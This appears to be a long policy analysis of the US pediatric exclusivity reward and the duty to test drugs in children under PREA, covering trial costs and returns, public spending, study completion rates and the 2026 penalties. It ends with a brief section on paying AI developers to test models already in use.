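In *Labeling changes and costs for clinical trials*, Sinha, Najafzadeh and colleagues (2018) examined 54 drugs that earned the six-month exclusivity extension between 2007 and 2012. Companies had tested these drugs in 141 trials with 20,240 children, typically running two or three trials per drug. The trials led the FDA to extend 29 existing uses to more children and approve 3 new uses, and 16 drugs gained new safety information.

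The team estimated the cost of the trials by multiplying the number of patients by industry figures for the cost per patient, then adding 10 percent a year for the money tied up. The median estimate was $36.4 million, with a quarter of estimates below $16.6 million and a quarter above $100.6 million. For the 48 drugs with financial data, the median net return was $176.0 million. The median ratio of net return to cost was 680 percent, or 6.8 as Li and colleagues expressed it.

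Accounts of the study differ on whether the $36.4 million paid for one trial or for all the trials of one drug. Brennan (2018), in *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?*, gives it as the cost per trial, and puts the total for all 141 trials at $4.9 billion. These figures are inconsistent. The total works out at an average of $34.8 million per trial. But if the median and quartiles described single trials, a quarter of the trials would have cost at least $100.6 million each, another quarter at least $36.4 million and another at least $16.6 million. Even if the cheapest quarter had cost nothing, the average would have been

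(0 + 16.6 + 36.4 + 100.6) ÷ 4 = $38.4 million

The $36.4 million must be the typical cost per drug. The average is much higher, about $91 million, because a few drugs had very expensive trials.

With two or three trials per drug, that comes to something like $12 million to $18 million for a typical pediatric trial, which is less than a typical trial for a new drug costs. Healio's *Trials for new therapeutic agents cost a median of $19 million* (2018) describes a separate study by Moore and colleagues of the main trials behind drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016.

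Even so, Sinha and colleagues may have overestimated the costs. Their total of $4.9 billion for 20,240 children is about $242,000 per child, including the cost of capital. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, the acid reflux trials cost about $46,000 per child before tax. Trials became more expensive in the years between, but probably not five times as expensive. If the true costs were lower, companies earned even more per dollar spent than the ratio of 6.8 suggests.

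The other side of the ratio is less certain. Sinha and colleagues used the additional revenue from each drug to estimate both the companies' return and the cost to consumers. Li and colleagues had halved their sales figures to allow for the company's other costs. Additional revenue also overstates the extra cost to the public, because buyers would still have paid for a generic. In the invented example, revenue rose by $6,000 but spending rose by $4,800.

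Adding the median cost to the median net return gives additional revenue of about $212 million for a typical drug, though this is only approximate because medians do not add up exactly. If generics had sold for half the original price, close to the FDA's assumption in 2001, the public would have spent about $106 million extra, almost three times what the trials cost.

The correction matters more for drugs with small returns. A quarter of the 48 drugs had a ratio of 0.8 or less, so their revenue was at most 1.8 times the cost of the trials. At half price, the public's extra spending on those drugs would have been at most 0.9 times that cost. For perhaps a quarter of the drugs, delaying generics may therefore have been slightly cheaper than paying for the trials outright.

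### Four cancer drugs

*Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, published in 2024, shows clear differences between drugs. Nine cancer drugs had earned the reward since 2010 with trials led by the Children's Oncology Group, and the revenue data needed for the analysis were available for four of them.

| Drug | Company | Trials | Revenue from the six months | New use approved in children |
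|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruxolitinib | Incyte | 2 | $741 million | No |
| Dasatinib | Bristol Myers Squibb | 5 | $389 million | Yes |
| Sunitinib | Pfizer | 2 | $65 million | No |
| Eribulin | Eisai | 3 | $42 million | No |

The 12 trials cost the companies $156 million, an average of $39 million per drug, and the six months of exclusivity were worth $1,237 million in revenue. That figure counts only the 55 percent of sales that generics would be expected to take. If half of it is left after the costs of making and selling the drugs, the companies gained about $618 million, four times what they spent on the trials. Ruxolitinib accounted for 60 percent of the total. On the same assumption, eribulin earned only $21 million and sunitinib about $32 million, so both companies lost money if their trials cost close to the average.

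Part of the study's total is a forecast, because generics of eribulin were expected in July 2027 and generics of ruxolitinib in December 2028. The average revenue per drug ranged from $228 million to $400 million, and the average cost of the trials from $20 million to $75 million, depending on assumptions about the cost of capital and how quickly generics take over.

The Children's Oncology Group, a publicly supported network, ran 9 of the 12 trials, and the study estimated trial costs from what companies paid the group. If those payments did not cover the full cost of keeping its hospitals and researchers ready, taxpayers made up the rest, then paid again through Medicare when generics were delayed.

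### Medicare and Medicaid

No public agency tracks what each six-month extension costs. Love, Ress and Cassedy of KEI write in *Mismatch between the cost to perform pediatric extension trials and the cost* (2023) that the FDA does not report how many children actually took part in the requested studies, what the studies cost, or what the delay in generics costs the public. They compared the number of children in each written request with what Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurance program for people on low incomes) spent on the drug in 2021.

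Two of their examples, the overactive bladder drug Myrbetriq and the lung cancer drug Gilotrif, called for about 50 patients each. The two programs spent $2.05 billion on Myrbetriq that year and $46 million on Gilotrif.

These figures are a full year's spending on each drug, most of which the programs would have paid with or without an extension. The delay costs them only a fraction of half a year's spending. Under the FDA's 2001 method, that fraction is 33 percent. It would be 55 percent if generics took 55 percent of the market and cost almost nothing. The last column below uses the 54-drug study's average of $242,000 per child.

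| | Myrbetriq | Gilotrif |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare and Medicaid spending, 2021 | $2.05 billion | $46 million |
| Half a year's spending | $1.02 billion | $23 million |
| Extra cost if the saving is 33 percent | $338 million | $8 million |
| Extra cost if the saving is 55 percent | $563 million | $13 million |
| Rough cost of a trial with 50 children | $12 million | $12 million |

For Gilotrif, the two programs would pay about what the trial costs, but for Myrbetriq they would pay at least 28 times as much for a study of the same size. Other buyers would add to both figures. In the examples that Love and colleagues give, Medicare and Medicaid made up 38 to 65 percent of a drug's US sales. Manufacturers' rebates would reduce the figures if the outlays do not already allow for them.

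The higher saving is realistic once several generic manufacturers compete. Medicare paid $265 for a tablet of the leukemia drug Gleevec, and generic tablets later sold for 34 cents. The price of the schizophrenia drug Latuda fell from $44.85 to 26 cents. Prices usually take time to fall that far, but the pediatric extension delays the whole decline by six months, so the FDA's old assumption of a 47 percent price cut now looks too small.

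The briefing's largest figure is $21 billion for Medicare's 2021 spending on the six price-negotiation drugs that had received the extension, although its own list adds up to $22.5 billion. Applying the FDA's 33 percent to half of the larger sum gives about $3.7 billion as the cost to Medicare of delaying generics of all six. That is a large amount for six sets of pediatric studies, but only about a sixth of the briefing's figure.

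Studies of actual spending support estimates of this size. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions for 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* (Hong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared what commercial insurers and Medicare spent on four drugs with what they would have spent if generics had arrived when the main patent expired. Delays of 7 to 13 months cost the insurers and Medicare $3.5 billion over two years. A seven-month delay for the arthritis drug Celebrex cost $726 million. The study covers delays of every kind, including those from additional patents, so pediatric exclusivity could account for only some of this money.

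An older estimate from Utah is much smaller. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a research review, reports that a six-month extension for three classes of drug cost the state's Medicaid program $2.2 million over 18 months, which would be about $430 million nationwide.

### A proposed copy for rare diseases

Despite these costs, lawmakers have often proposed the same reward for other kinds of research. One plan would have given any existing drug six more months of exclusivity if the FDA later approved it for a rare disease. *Six-Month Market Exclusivity Extensions To Promote Research Offer Substantial Returns* (2017) estimated how much companies would have gained from this on 13 drugs that won such approvals between 2005 and 2010. The median cost of the trials was $29.8 million, the median gain from the extra six months would have been $94.6 million,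 and the median net return would have been $82.4 million. Drugs with higher sales would have earned more.

The companies had run all 13 sets of trials without the reward. If the plan had been in force, patients and insurers would have paid for research that companies did anyway. The plan might also have prompted other trials, but their number can't be estimated from those 13 drugs. This doubt applies less to pediatric exclusivity, because companies had done few of these studies before 1997.

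### Cheaper ways to pay companies

Sinha and colleagues suggested that the government could set a fixed award for each requested study that the company would claim after finishing the study. In a passage Brennan quotes, they argued that companies would not have to wait years to recover their money and that the public would save most on the best-selling drugs.

Trials of the nine drugs that Li and colleagues studied cost the companies $127.2 million after tax. Paying them twice that, as House Democrats proposed in 2001, would have cost about $255 million, compared with the $1.62 billion they gained from exclusivity. The table below also includes two schemes that would limit exclusivity without ending it. The Senate's 2007 plan would have given blockbusters three months of exclusivity, and a hypothetical cap would limit a company's gain to five times the cost of its trials.

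| Scheme | Total for nine drugs, after tax | Acid reflux drug | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months for every drug | $1.62 billion | $515 million | $4 million |
| Three months for blockbusters | $950 million | $257 million | $4 million |
| Six months, with gains capped at five times cost | $520 million | $35 million | $4 million |
| Payment of twice the cost | $255 million | $14 million | $26 million |

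Only the payment based on cost would have covered the antibiotic trials. Reducing the reward for best-sellers does not help a drug whose sales are too low to cover the cost of its trials. The payment would also work for old drugs with no protection left to extend.

A payment of twice the cost may not be enough for a blockbuster, though. It would have given the reflux drug's maker a profit of $6.9 million. By the method of Li and colleagues, the drug was earning about $1.3 billion a year after tax, so the company would have lost about $13 million if the trials had found a pediatric side effect that cut sales by 1 percent for a single year. A cautious manager might have turned the payment down. Exclusivity pays so much for best-sellers that this risk hardly matters. A smaller payment might therefore need to come with a requirement to test, at least for the drugs where the public would save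 the most.

Paying a multiple of the cost also rewards waste, because a company that spends an extra dollar gets two back. Fixing the price in advance removes that motive, but then the FDA has to set the right price. Healio reports that the trials of new drugs in the study by Moore and colleagues cost from less than $5 million to $346.8 million. Trials without a comparison group averaged $13.5 million, and those with one averaged $35.1 million. A scale based on the design and the number of patients, both of which the written request already specifies, would therefore work better than a single price.

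With a cap, the government has to check what a company spent, but Congress doesn't have to provide any money. A cap would have removed two-thirds of the nine companies' gains without reducing the gains on the three drugs that earned less than five times their costs. In FDA's 2001 projection, a single drug accounted for 11 percent of the public's cost over 20 years, or about $1.5 billion, so limiting the gains on a few drugs can save a lot of money.

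The limit is hard to apply. If the extra protection ended when the company reached its limit, the reflux drug would have had about 12 extra days, and generic manufacturers could not have known far in advance when to start production. Alternatively, the company could keep the full six months and repay the excess to the government. Manufacturers would then know the end date and taxpayers would get some money back, but patients would still face high prices and some would still go without the drug.

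KEI's *Letter to FDA on the Cost to the Public* (2023) proposed that the FDA estimate the cost of a study and the cost of delaying generics before issuing a written request. If the delay would cost much more, the agency would look into public funding for the study instead. KEI thought the FDA could do this under existing law, and noted that companies regularly lobby the agency to issue requests. Under KEI's test, Gilotrif would probably have kept the ordinary reward, while the Myrbetriq study would have been a candidate for public money. This division is sensible if a public program can run the study.

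### The NIH program as a test of direct funding

In 2002 Congress created a program for drugs the reward could not cover, and it has produced useful results with very little money. At FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), Aaron Pawlyk of the NIH's child health institute said it had led to 26 label updates, with 11 more on the way. Anjali Deshmukh, speaking for the American Academy of Pediatrics, said it had studied or was studying more than 100 drugs in children. The program had also measured how much of each of more than 20 drugs passes into breast milk, and it trains specialists in how drugs work in children.

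According to Deshmukh, the program has never had its own appropriation and has run on a flat $25 million a year, though Congress authorized far more in 2002. The NIH asks its institutes to contribute. By 2022, rising research costs had cut the value of the $25 million roughly in half.

At $25 million a year since 2002, the program has spent around $575 million, or $22 million for each label update. If the 11 pending updates go through, the cost per update will fall to about $16 million. Both per-update figures include spending on training and other research. The median drug in the 54-drug study cost its maker $36.4 million to test, and the public paid more than that.

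The comparison favors the NIH because its trials are of a cheaper kind. Deshmukh said the program had been able to afford only phase 1 and phase 2 trials, which it uses to measure safety and how children's bodies handle a drug, and not the large phase 3 trials that test whether a drug works when adult results cannot settle the question. Its record therefore shows that universities and hospitals can produce data good enough to change a label at fairly low cost, but not that they could run large trials for less than companies do.

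Replacing exclusivity would also take far more money. The trials of the 54 drugs, which earned their rewards over a little more than five years, cost $4.9 billion. That is about $930 million a year, or 37 times the NIH program's budget. Even if Sinha and colleagues overestimated the costs threefold, Congress would have to find about $310 million a year, whereas the Academy was asking for $50 million.

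In fiscal year 2025, however, the money for trials fell. Pawlyk told the FDA meeting that the institute had to cap spending on the program's clinical contracts at $11 million, down from $18 million, because of the way the NIH was using contracts. There was still plenty to study. The Pediatric Pharmacy Association's 2025 list of drugs that may be unsuitable for children included 39 drugs and drug classes and 10 inactive ingredients, and for 69 percent of them the evidence was of low or very low quality. The association's speakers also asked for more data on two old antibiotics, metronidazole and doxycycline.

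### The case for exclusivity

The NIH program's finances are the most persuasive argument for leaving the reward alone. Congress did not deliver most of the money it promised the program, whereas a company that completes its studies gets six months of protection without a vote. A company is more likely to start a long trial if it cannot lose the reward in a budget dispute. The FDA also does not have to negotiate a price.

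Under exclusivity, the public also pays nothing for a trial that never finishes. If a company cannot recruit enough children, it bears the loss. A fixed payment on completion would keep this advantage, but ordinary research contracts do not, because the NIH has to pay its contractors as the work goes on.

Exclusivity costs the government money, although supporters sometimes treat it as free. Pink Sheet's *Pediatric Exclusivity Breaks 3-Month Cap In House, But Still Must Find Offset* reported that sponsors of the 2007 House bill, which kept the full six months for every drug, still had to find savings elsewhere in the budget to pay for it. The government pays through higher drug prices in Medicare and Medicaid, where the cost is harder to see than a budget line for pediatric research would be. The cost also falls on people according to which drug they need, even though an adult with an overactive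 bladder has no more reason than anyone else to pay for a children's trial.

Companies' ability to run trials is an advantage of the present system, though a smaller one than the industry suggested in 2007. Companies know their own drugs, hold the earlier data and can make a liquid form, which a university usually cannot. But in cancer they relied heavily on a publicly supported network. At the 2025 meeting, Leanne West of the International Children's Advisory Network, a patients' group, said that young members had written to the FDA after learning that some companies were closing their pediatric centers of excellence. If so, 28 years of rewards had not made pediatric research a permanent part of those companies.

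Congress could keep the automatic reward and still recover some of the excess. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* suggests that manufacturers could put part of their returns into pediatric research. A levy on the largest rewards would fund that research without depending on companies' goodwill or a yearly appropriation. Ruxolitinib's six months of pediatric exclusivity are worth an estimated $741 million in revenue, and 3.4 percent of that would pay for the NIH program for a year.

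## 2017 to 2026: how the duty to test came to produce most pediatric studies

Most new pediatric information on American drug labels now comes from studies that PREA requires and that earn the company nothing. Dionna Green, director of the FDA's Office of Pediatric Therapeutics, said at the agency's public meeting in September 2025 that PREA was driving pediatric drug development "to a much greater extent than the incentive program."

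Green's evidence was a tally of label changes. The FDA counted 1,313 between 1998 and 2024, and credited 838 of them to PREA alone and 261 to the reward alone. Another 132 came from studies done under both laws, 48 from the old Pediatric Rule, and 34 from the publicly funded NIH program. (The NIH's own figure for its program is 26, perhaps because the two agencies count differently.)

The duty to test was already ahead in October 2011, when the Institute of Medicine's count was 425. Subtracting that count from the new one gives the increase over the next 13 years, a period about as long as the one before it. The early figures come from rounded percentages, so the split is approximate.

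| Source of the label change | July 1998 to October 2011 | October 2011 to end of 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty alone (PREA or the Pediatric Rule) | 230 | 656 | 886 |
| Reward alone | 149 | 112 | 261 |
| Both | 47 | 85 | 132 |
| All changes, including NIH studies | 425 | 888 | 1,313 |

Label changes from studies done only under the duty to test rose from about 17 a year to about 50, while those from studies done only for the reward fell from about 11 a year to between 8 and 9. Companies kept seeking the reward, but the growth came from required studies.

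Part of that growth came from delayed studies. The FDA often lets companies finish pediatric studies after it approves a drug for adults, so the results of many studies required in the 2000s reached labels only in the 2010s. PREA also applies to many products; Karst puts the number assessed under it since 2012 at 541.

Congress also made the duty easier for the FDA to impose. Since 2012, the agency has been able to order a study of a drug already on sale without first offering the reward, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Research Into Pediatric Uses for Drugs and Biological Products*.

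### What a count of label changes can show

Label changes are a crude measure, because a dosing study for a new liquid version of an old tablet can count as much as a large trial showing that a drug doesn't work in children. PREA also applies again each time a company seeks a new use, dosage form or dosing schedule, whereas a company normally earns the reward only once for each active moiety. A company that keeps modifying a drug may therefore add several label changes to PREA's total but only one to the reward's.

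The tally also does not distinguish studies that the FDA could have required from those it could only request. Some of the 261 changes credited to the reward alone must come from studies that PREA could not require, such as the trials of osteoporosis drugs in children with brittle bones. If Congress had abolished the reward in 2003, doctors would probably not have those results.

But the figure of 838 probably overstates what PREA added. Companies accepted most written requests, and the maker of a best-seller would often have tested it for the six months of exclusivity even if the law had not required the study. Nobody knows how many of the 838 changes would have happened without the requirement.

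The count is more useful for comparing costs. For a typical drug that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012, the public paid about $106 million extra while it waited for generics. The 886 changes credited to the duty alone did not delay generics. Companies paid for those trials, though they may have recovered some of the money through their prices. Even if the reward could have produced most of the same studies, it would have been an expensive way to get them.

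### The 2017 change for cancer drugs

Cancer was the main gap in PREA, because children rarely get the common adult cancers, so the FDA often waived the studies. In 2017 Congress changed the rule for new cancer drugs. The duty to study them in children now depends on whether the drug acts on a molecule that is "substantially relevant" to the growth or progression of a childhood cancer, not on whether children get the adult disease.

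The FDA publishes a list of target molecules that may trigger a study and another of those for which it automatically waives the requirement. It can also require a study of a drug whose target is on neither list. The company must study dosing, safety and "preliminary efficacy," meaning early signs that the drug works. That is less than PREA normally requires, which makes sense when only a few dozen children may have a given tumor. The FDA can still defer or waive the study.

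By June 2025, companies had planned 73 pediatric studies under the new test. The FDA estimates that it could have required only 14 of them under the old one. Twenty-seven of the studies involve approved drugs, and the other 46 involve drugs still in development, some of which will presumably never reach the market.

The increase from 14 to 73 is a good measure of how much power the FDA gained, but a weaker guide to how much extra research children will get. The figures count planned studies, and companies have a poor record of finishing required studies on time. The 14 also includes only studies that the FDA could have required without its new power. Companies might have done some of the other 59 in return for six months of exclusivity, since cancer was already the largest category of research under that reward in 2007, although the maker of a drug with small sales would have had little reason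 to volunteer.

Difficulty recruiting patients may also limit the benefit. If several companies have to test drugs that act on the same molecule, they compete for the same few patients. Congress told the FDA to consider how such companies could work together, but each must still meet its own requirement.

In February 2026 Congress extended the approach to combinations of drugs. *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act*, a summary by the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, explains that the FDA will be able to require a company to test its new drug together with a generic that doctors already use as standard treatment for a childhood cancer, or with another of the company's own approved cancer drugs. The change applies to applications submitted from February 2029, so results are unlikely to reach doctors before the 2030s.

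### Paying for studies that PREA already requires

The 132 label changes credited to both laws are a tenth of the total, but a third of the 393 changes that involved the reward. In those 132 cases, a company could earn six months of exclusivity at least partly for work it was required to do.

The FDA's draft guidance of May 2023 would make it harder to earn the reward with required studies. Those studies could still count, but only if the company also did something more, such as testing the drug in a second disease or a younger age group.

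The draft changes what a company must do to qualify but not the size of the reward, so how much the public would save depends on how much additional work the FDA demands. If the agency settled for one small dosing study, the maker of a blockbuster drug could still collect hundreds of millions of dollars for a few million dollars of extra research.

Companies have reasons to object, one of them legal. Congress renewed the reward knowing that required studies could earn it. A company that planned its trials on that understanding would lose a large sum to a policy change that Congress never voted on. But companies have never had a right to a written request. The FDA has often rejected proposals, and under the draft it would reject one more kind.

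Another objection is the cost. Karst, a lawyer who has written about both laws since 2000, argues that PREA studies can make a profitable drug "unprofitable and effectively worthless," because the requirement applies however badly the drug sells. The complaint is reasonable, but exclusivity does little to address it, because six extra months are worth least for the drugs whose sales are least able to cover the trials.

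The best argument against the draft is that the reward makes companies finish their studies. A company that misses the deadline for completing the requested studies can lose all six months of exclusivity, worth about $212 million in revenue for a typical drug. Until 2026, a company that missed a PREA deadline faced little more than a letter. Withdrawing the reward from required studies may therefore delay some of them unless the FDA has another way to enforce its deadlines.

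The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in September 2025, more than two years after issuing it. Draft guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not binding.

### How many required studies companies finish

In *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (2025), McGonigle, Naci and colleagues followed the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023. The FDA required pediatric studies after approval for 179 of the 552 drugs. Companies later discontinued 13 of those 179, which left 166 drugs and 338 studies.

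By the end of 2024, the original deadlines for 222 of the studies had passed. Companies had completed 54 of these studies (24.3 percent) on time and 68 late, for a total of 122 (55.0 percent). The other 100 were unfinished. Half of the 222 had received at least one extension. Including studies that the FDA had replaced with a new version due later, 126 had a new deadline, on average 2.9 years after the old one.

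Ten years after approval, companies should have finished 92.0 percent of the studies, but the team estimates that they had finished 59.5 percent. Completion rates show little sign of improvement. For drugs approved between 2011 and 2023, about 25 percent of studies were complete after five years, compared with 27 percent in an earlier analysis that used the same methods on drugs approved between 2007 and 2014.

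These figures make PREA look somewhat worse than it is. The team counted only studies still outstanding when the FDA approved the drug, so companies that finished their pediatric work beforehand do not appear. It also left out requirements that came with a new use or dosage form of an older drug. An unfinished study is not always a violation, because the company may have an extension or the FDA may have dropped the requirement. In 2015, for example, the FDA asked for two pediatric studies of rolapitant, which treats nausea from chemotherapy. It modified them in 2019 and released the company from both in 2020 without a public explanation.

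Companies were least likely to finish the studies that doctors most need.

| Main purpose of the study | Average time planned | Completed, of those due | Completed on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the drug works | 6.5 years | 48 of 103 (47 percent) | 19 percent |
| Safety | 5.3 years | 39 of 70 (56 percent) | 29 percent |
| How the body handles the drug | 3.2 years | 35 of 49 (71 percent) | 29 percent |

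Some of the delay is understandable. When the FDA defers a pediatric study until after approval, recruitment becomes harder because doctors can already prescribe the drug to children off-label. But the team could not establish how much of the delay came from recruitment and how much from companies that were in no hurry, because the FDA publishes only vague reasons for extensions. One standard entry, "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management," could describe almost any problem with a trial.

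Required studies in adults take less time. McGonigle and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies planned two to three years for post-approval studies of adults and were more likely to finish on time. RAPS's *Study*, a news report from July 2026, says companies completed their required or promised post-approval studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs. The gap between this figure and the PREA figure is wide, although the two are not directly comparable because the PREA figure counts studies rather than drugs. Children are harder to recruit, and until 2026 a company could be fined for neglecting a required study in adults but not one in children.

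The results varied by type of medicine. Companies completed 64 percent of the studies of drugs for infections, compared with 40 percent for drugs that act on the nervous system. None of the 15 studies of drugs that act on the immune system finished on time. The result for infections is encouraging because the reward did worst in areas that included infections. Companies often declined written requests for these drugs, probably because many sell too little for six more months of exclusivity to matter, but they can't decline a PREA study for that reason.

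Newborns have gained less than older children from either law. Of the 338 studies, 18 percent were meant to include newborns and 79 percent adolescents. Green told the FDA meeting that most medicines doctors give newborns are still used off-label. The children's age made no clear difference to whether a company finished a study, so newborns lose out mainly because the FDA requires fewer studies of them.

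### Why bad news took longer

A finished study helps doctors only when its results reach the label. The 222 studies covered 117 drugs, and by the end of 2024 the labels of 64 of those drugs had changed. Forty-five drugs gained approval for use in children, 12 had an existing approval extended to more ages, and only 7 gained a statement that they had not proved safe or effective in children.

Extensions to more ages came an average of 3.8 years after the drug's original approval, and new pediatric approvals came after an average of 5.7 years. Findings that a drug had no benefit or was unsafe took an average of 8.3 years, 2.6 years longer than new pediatric approvals. During that extra time, doctors could keep prescribing children a drug that did not help them or was unsafe.

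Companies have a motive to delay unfavorable results, which may end a drug's off-label sales to children. Exclusivity offsets this motive because companies earn it whatever the results. Under PREA alone, a company whose drug fails in children has paid for a result that can only reduce its sales.

The figures also fit more innocent explanations. A company can often extend an approval to younger children with a short dosing study, relying on earlier trials to show that the drug works. Showing that a drug does not work usually takes a full trial, which companies plan to run for twice as long. After a disappointing result, the company or the FDA may want more analysis, or another trial with a different dose, before giving up on the drug.

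The type of disease may also matter, and the team's comparison did not adjust for it. Drugs for digestive and metabolic conditions, including diabetes, took an average of 9.2 years to get any pediatric information on their labels. If several of the 7 unsuccessful drugs belonged to that group, the delay may have come more from the difficulty of the trials than from their results.

Seven drugs are too few for a precise average, and these varied so much that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 11 years. The lower end of that range is no longer than the average for approvals. It is reasonable to suspect that companies held back bad results, but the team measured time from the drug's approval, not from the end of the trial, so its figures cannot show whether companies did that or simply got the results later.

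### Letters without fines

Speaking for the American Academy of Pediatrics, Anjali Deshmukh told the FDA meeting that too many companies finish their PREA studies late, ask for repeated deferrals or ignore their obligations. Until 2026, companies risked little by doing so.

Since 2013 the FDA has had to send a noncompliance letter to any company that misses a PREA deadline. The company has 45 days to reply and can ask for more time in its reply. The agency posts both letters on its website 60 days after sending its own. As McGonigle and colleagues point out, the FDA tracks the progress of required studies and often knows long in advance that one is behind schedule, but it cannot send the letter until the final deadline has passed. It is also unclear how consistently the FDA sends these letters.

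Many companies never reach that point, because the FDA approves about 70 percent of requests for extensions. By 2023 it had granted more than 700 extensions, and it classified 250 studies as delayed.

The agency could also declare the drug misbranded and go to court to stop its sale or seize the stock. This power was of little use because exercising it would take the drug away from adults who depended on it.

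Delay also saves money. Suppose that a drug's pediatric trials cost $36.4 million, the median in the 54-drug study of the reward, and that money is worth 10 percent a year to the company, as that study assumed. Putting the trials off by 2.9 years, the average change in deadline, saves about a quarter of their cost in present value:

$36.4 million × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.10^2.9) ≈ $8.8 million

That is about $3 million for each year of delay. Even managers acting in good faith can easily put off a pediatric study that brings in no revenue and carries no fine when they have other trials to staff.

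### The 2026 penalties

In 2023, House members introduced a bill to allow fines, and senators introduced a similar one in 2024. Neither passed. Congress included the change in a large spending law, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, which took effect on February 3, 2026.

Section 6602 of that law makes PREA violations subject to the drug law's ordinary penalties, which, as Karst notes, include prison as well as fines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1262* (2025), the bill on which the section is based, also added PREA to the list of requirements that carry civil fines. The FDA can seek penalties only if the company "demonstrated a lack of due diligence." Before seeking them, it must send a noncompliance letter, wait 45 days for a reply and decide whether the company made a serious effort. The agency still cannot withdraw the drug's approval.

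A fine suits this problem better than either of the older sanctions, because it penalizes the company without taking the medicine away from adults. To deter delay, the fine would have to exceed what the company saves by delaying. Based on the figures above, that is several million dollars for a typical drug and more for one with expensive trials.

The due diligence test may limit how often the FDA can use its new power. PREA's section of the U.S. Code does not define due diligence. A company that cannot find enough patients will presumably pass, as it should, but so may one that has moved slowly and kept good records. To get its studies deferred, a company must give the FDA evidence that it is doing or will do them with due diligence, and it must update that evidence when it asks for an extension. If the FDA has granted two or three extensions on that basis, it will find it awkward to argue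 that the company was not trying. An extension also moves the deadline, so the company has not missed it. The FDA could probably do more to speed up studies by refusing weak requests for extensions than by issuing fines.

Tougher enforcement could lead companies to withdraw drugs, since the FDA cannot penalize a company over a drug it no longer sells. If the trials would cost more than the drug is likely to earn, the company may take it off the market. Adults would then lose a treatment, with no new information about its use in children. Karst regards this as the danger of PREA in general. The danger is real for drugs with small sales, though the FDA can reduce it by waiving studies that are impracticable or that few children would benefit from.

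No penalty seems to have become public by early December 2026, which is not surprising. The House version of the bill allowed penalties only for failures at least 180 days after the law took effect. If the final law kept that clause, as it kept the bill's wording on due diligence, the FDA could penalize only failures from August 2, 2026 onward. Allowing for the 45-day reply period, the earliest possible penalty would have come in mid-September. It is also uncertain whether a study already overdue in August counts as a new failure. If it does not, the FDA cannot fine companies for much of the existing backlog.

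The law requires the FDA's five-yearly report to Congress to list every penalty, with the drug, the company and the amount. The latest report was due in the summer of 2026, though it is unclear whether the FDA met the deadline. It covers the period up to June 2025, before the penalties existed, so the first official list of fines may not appear until 2031 unless the agency publishes one sooner.

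## Applying the precedent to AI models already in use

Just as doctors can give children a medicine tested only in adults, people can use a general-purpose AI model for purposes its developer did not test, such as counseling a teenager or managing a company's accounts. Developers run many safety evaluations, which are structured tests for dangerous abilities or harmful behavior, but they cannot foresee every use. A deployed model, meaning one already released, may therefore need tests that nobody ran beforehand.

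One option, based on the pediatric program, is to pay the developer to run those tests. Several authors want to pay developers for safety work in general, and others take the FDA as a model for AI regulation, but no published plan seems to reward a developer for testing a released model at a regulator's request. How such a scheme might work therefore has to be inferred from the drug record and current AI practice.

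### Proposals to pay developers

The most detailed proposals use the tax system. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a plan from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public policy on managing risk. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group was about to urge Republicans to put the credit in that year's budget package.

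The credit would be a poor way to pay for a particular test. It covers eight broad areas, including data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, and the company chooses among them, whereas the FDA specifies the study in its written request. A developer that ran the same evaluation every year would also lose the credit in the second year unless its total spending rose.

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They propose a credit for safety research, a tax break for customers who buy secure products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) adds priority in government purchasing, access to government data, and a presidential medal.

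Arbel bases the proposal on the tax credit for developing orphan drugs. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent additional money. Arbel thinks AI developers need a similar incentive, and cites OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured and then provided 1 to 2 percent. The pediatric record supports the case for an incentive, since drug companies could afford trials in children before 1997 but mostly didn't run them. But six months of exclusivity was usually worth far more than the trials cost, while a 25 percent credit would leave an AI developer paying three-quarters of the cost of a test it had not wanted to run.

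Arbel concedes that it is hard to tell safety research from ordinary work on making models more capable, but doubts that companies would divert a modest subsidy to capability research, which they already fund generously. That seems too confident, because a company can profit from the subsidy without diverting anything, by relabeling work it was going to do anyway.

Two other proposals resemble the pediatric program less. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure developers and spend some of the fees on matching their contributions to safety research. A project with many contributors would get a larger match than one with a single backer, which suits shared research better than tests of one company's product. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests that a developer could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model has caused no safety issues after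 a set time. This would reward a clean record, which a developer can maintain partly by not looking for problems.

### The FDA as a model for AI

The literature on an "FDA for AI" is mostly about the agency's power to keep a product off the market. *Safe before sale* (2023), from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, examines what oversight of general-purpose models could borrow from the FDA. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell's "An FDA for AI?", recommends seriously considering a system in which developers need approval for their most advanced models. Pediatric exclusivity, by contrast, concerns products already on sale.

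The AI Now Institute (2024), another research group, thought the FDA's approach would work best for a finished application, because testers can check whether it is safe and effective for a specific purpose. It thought that applying the approach to the underlying general-purpose model could raise problems that nobody can solve. This is a serious objection to requiring approval before release, but a weaker one to testing afterward, because by then people are using the model for particular purposes and a regulator can ask for tests of one of those uses.

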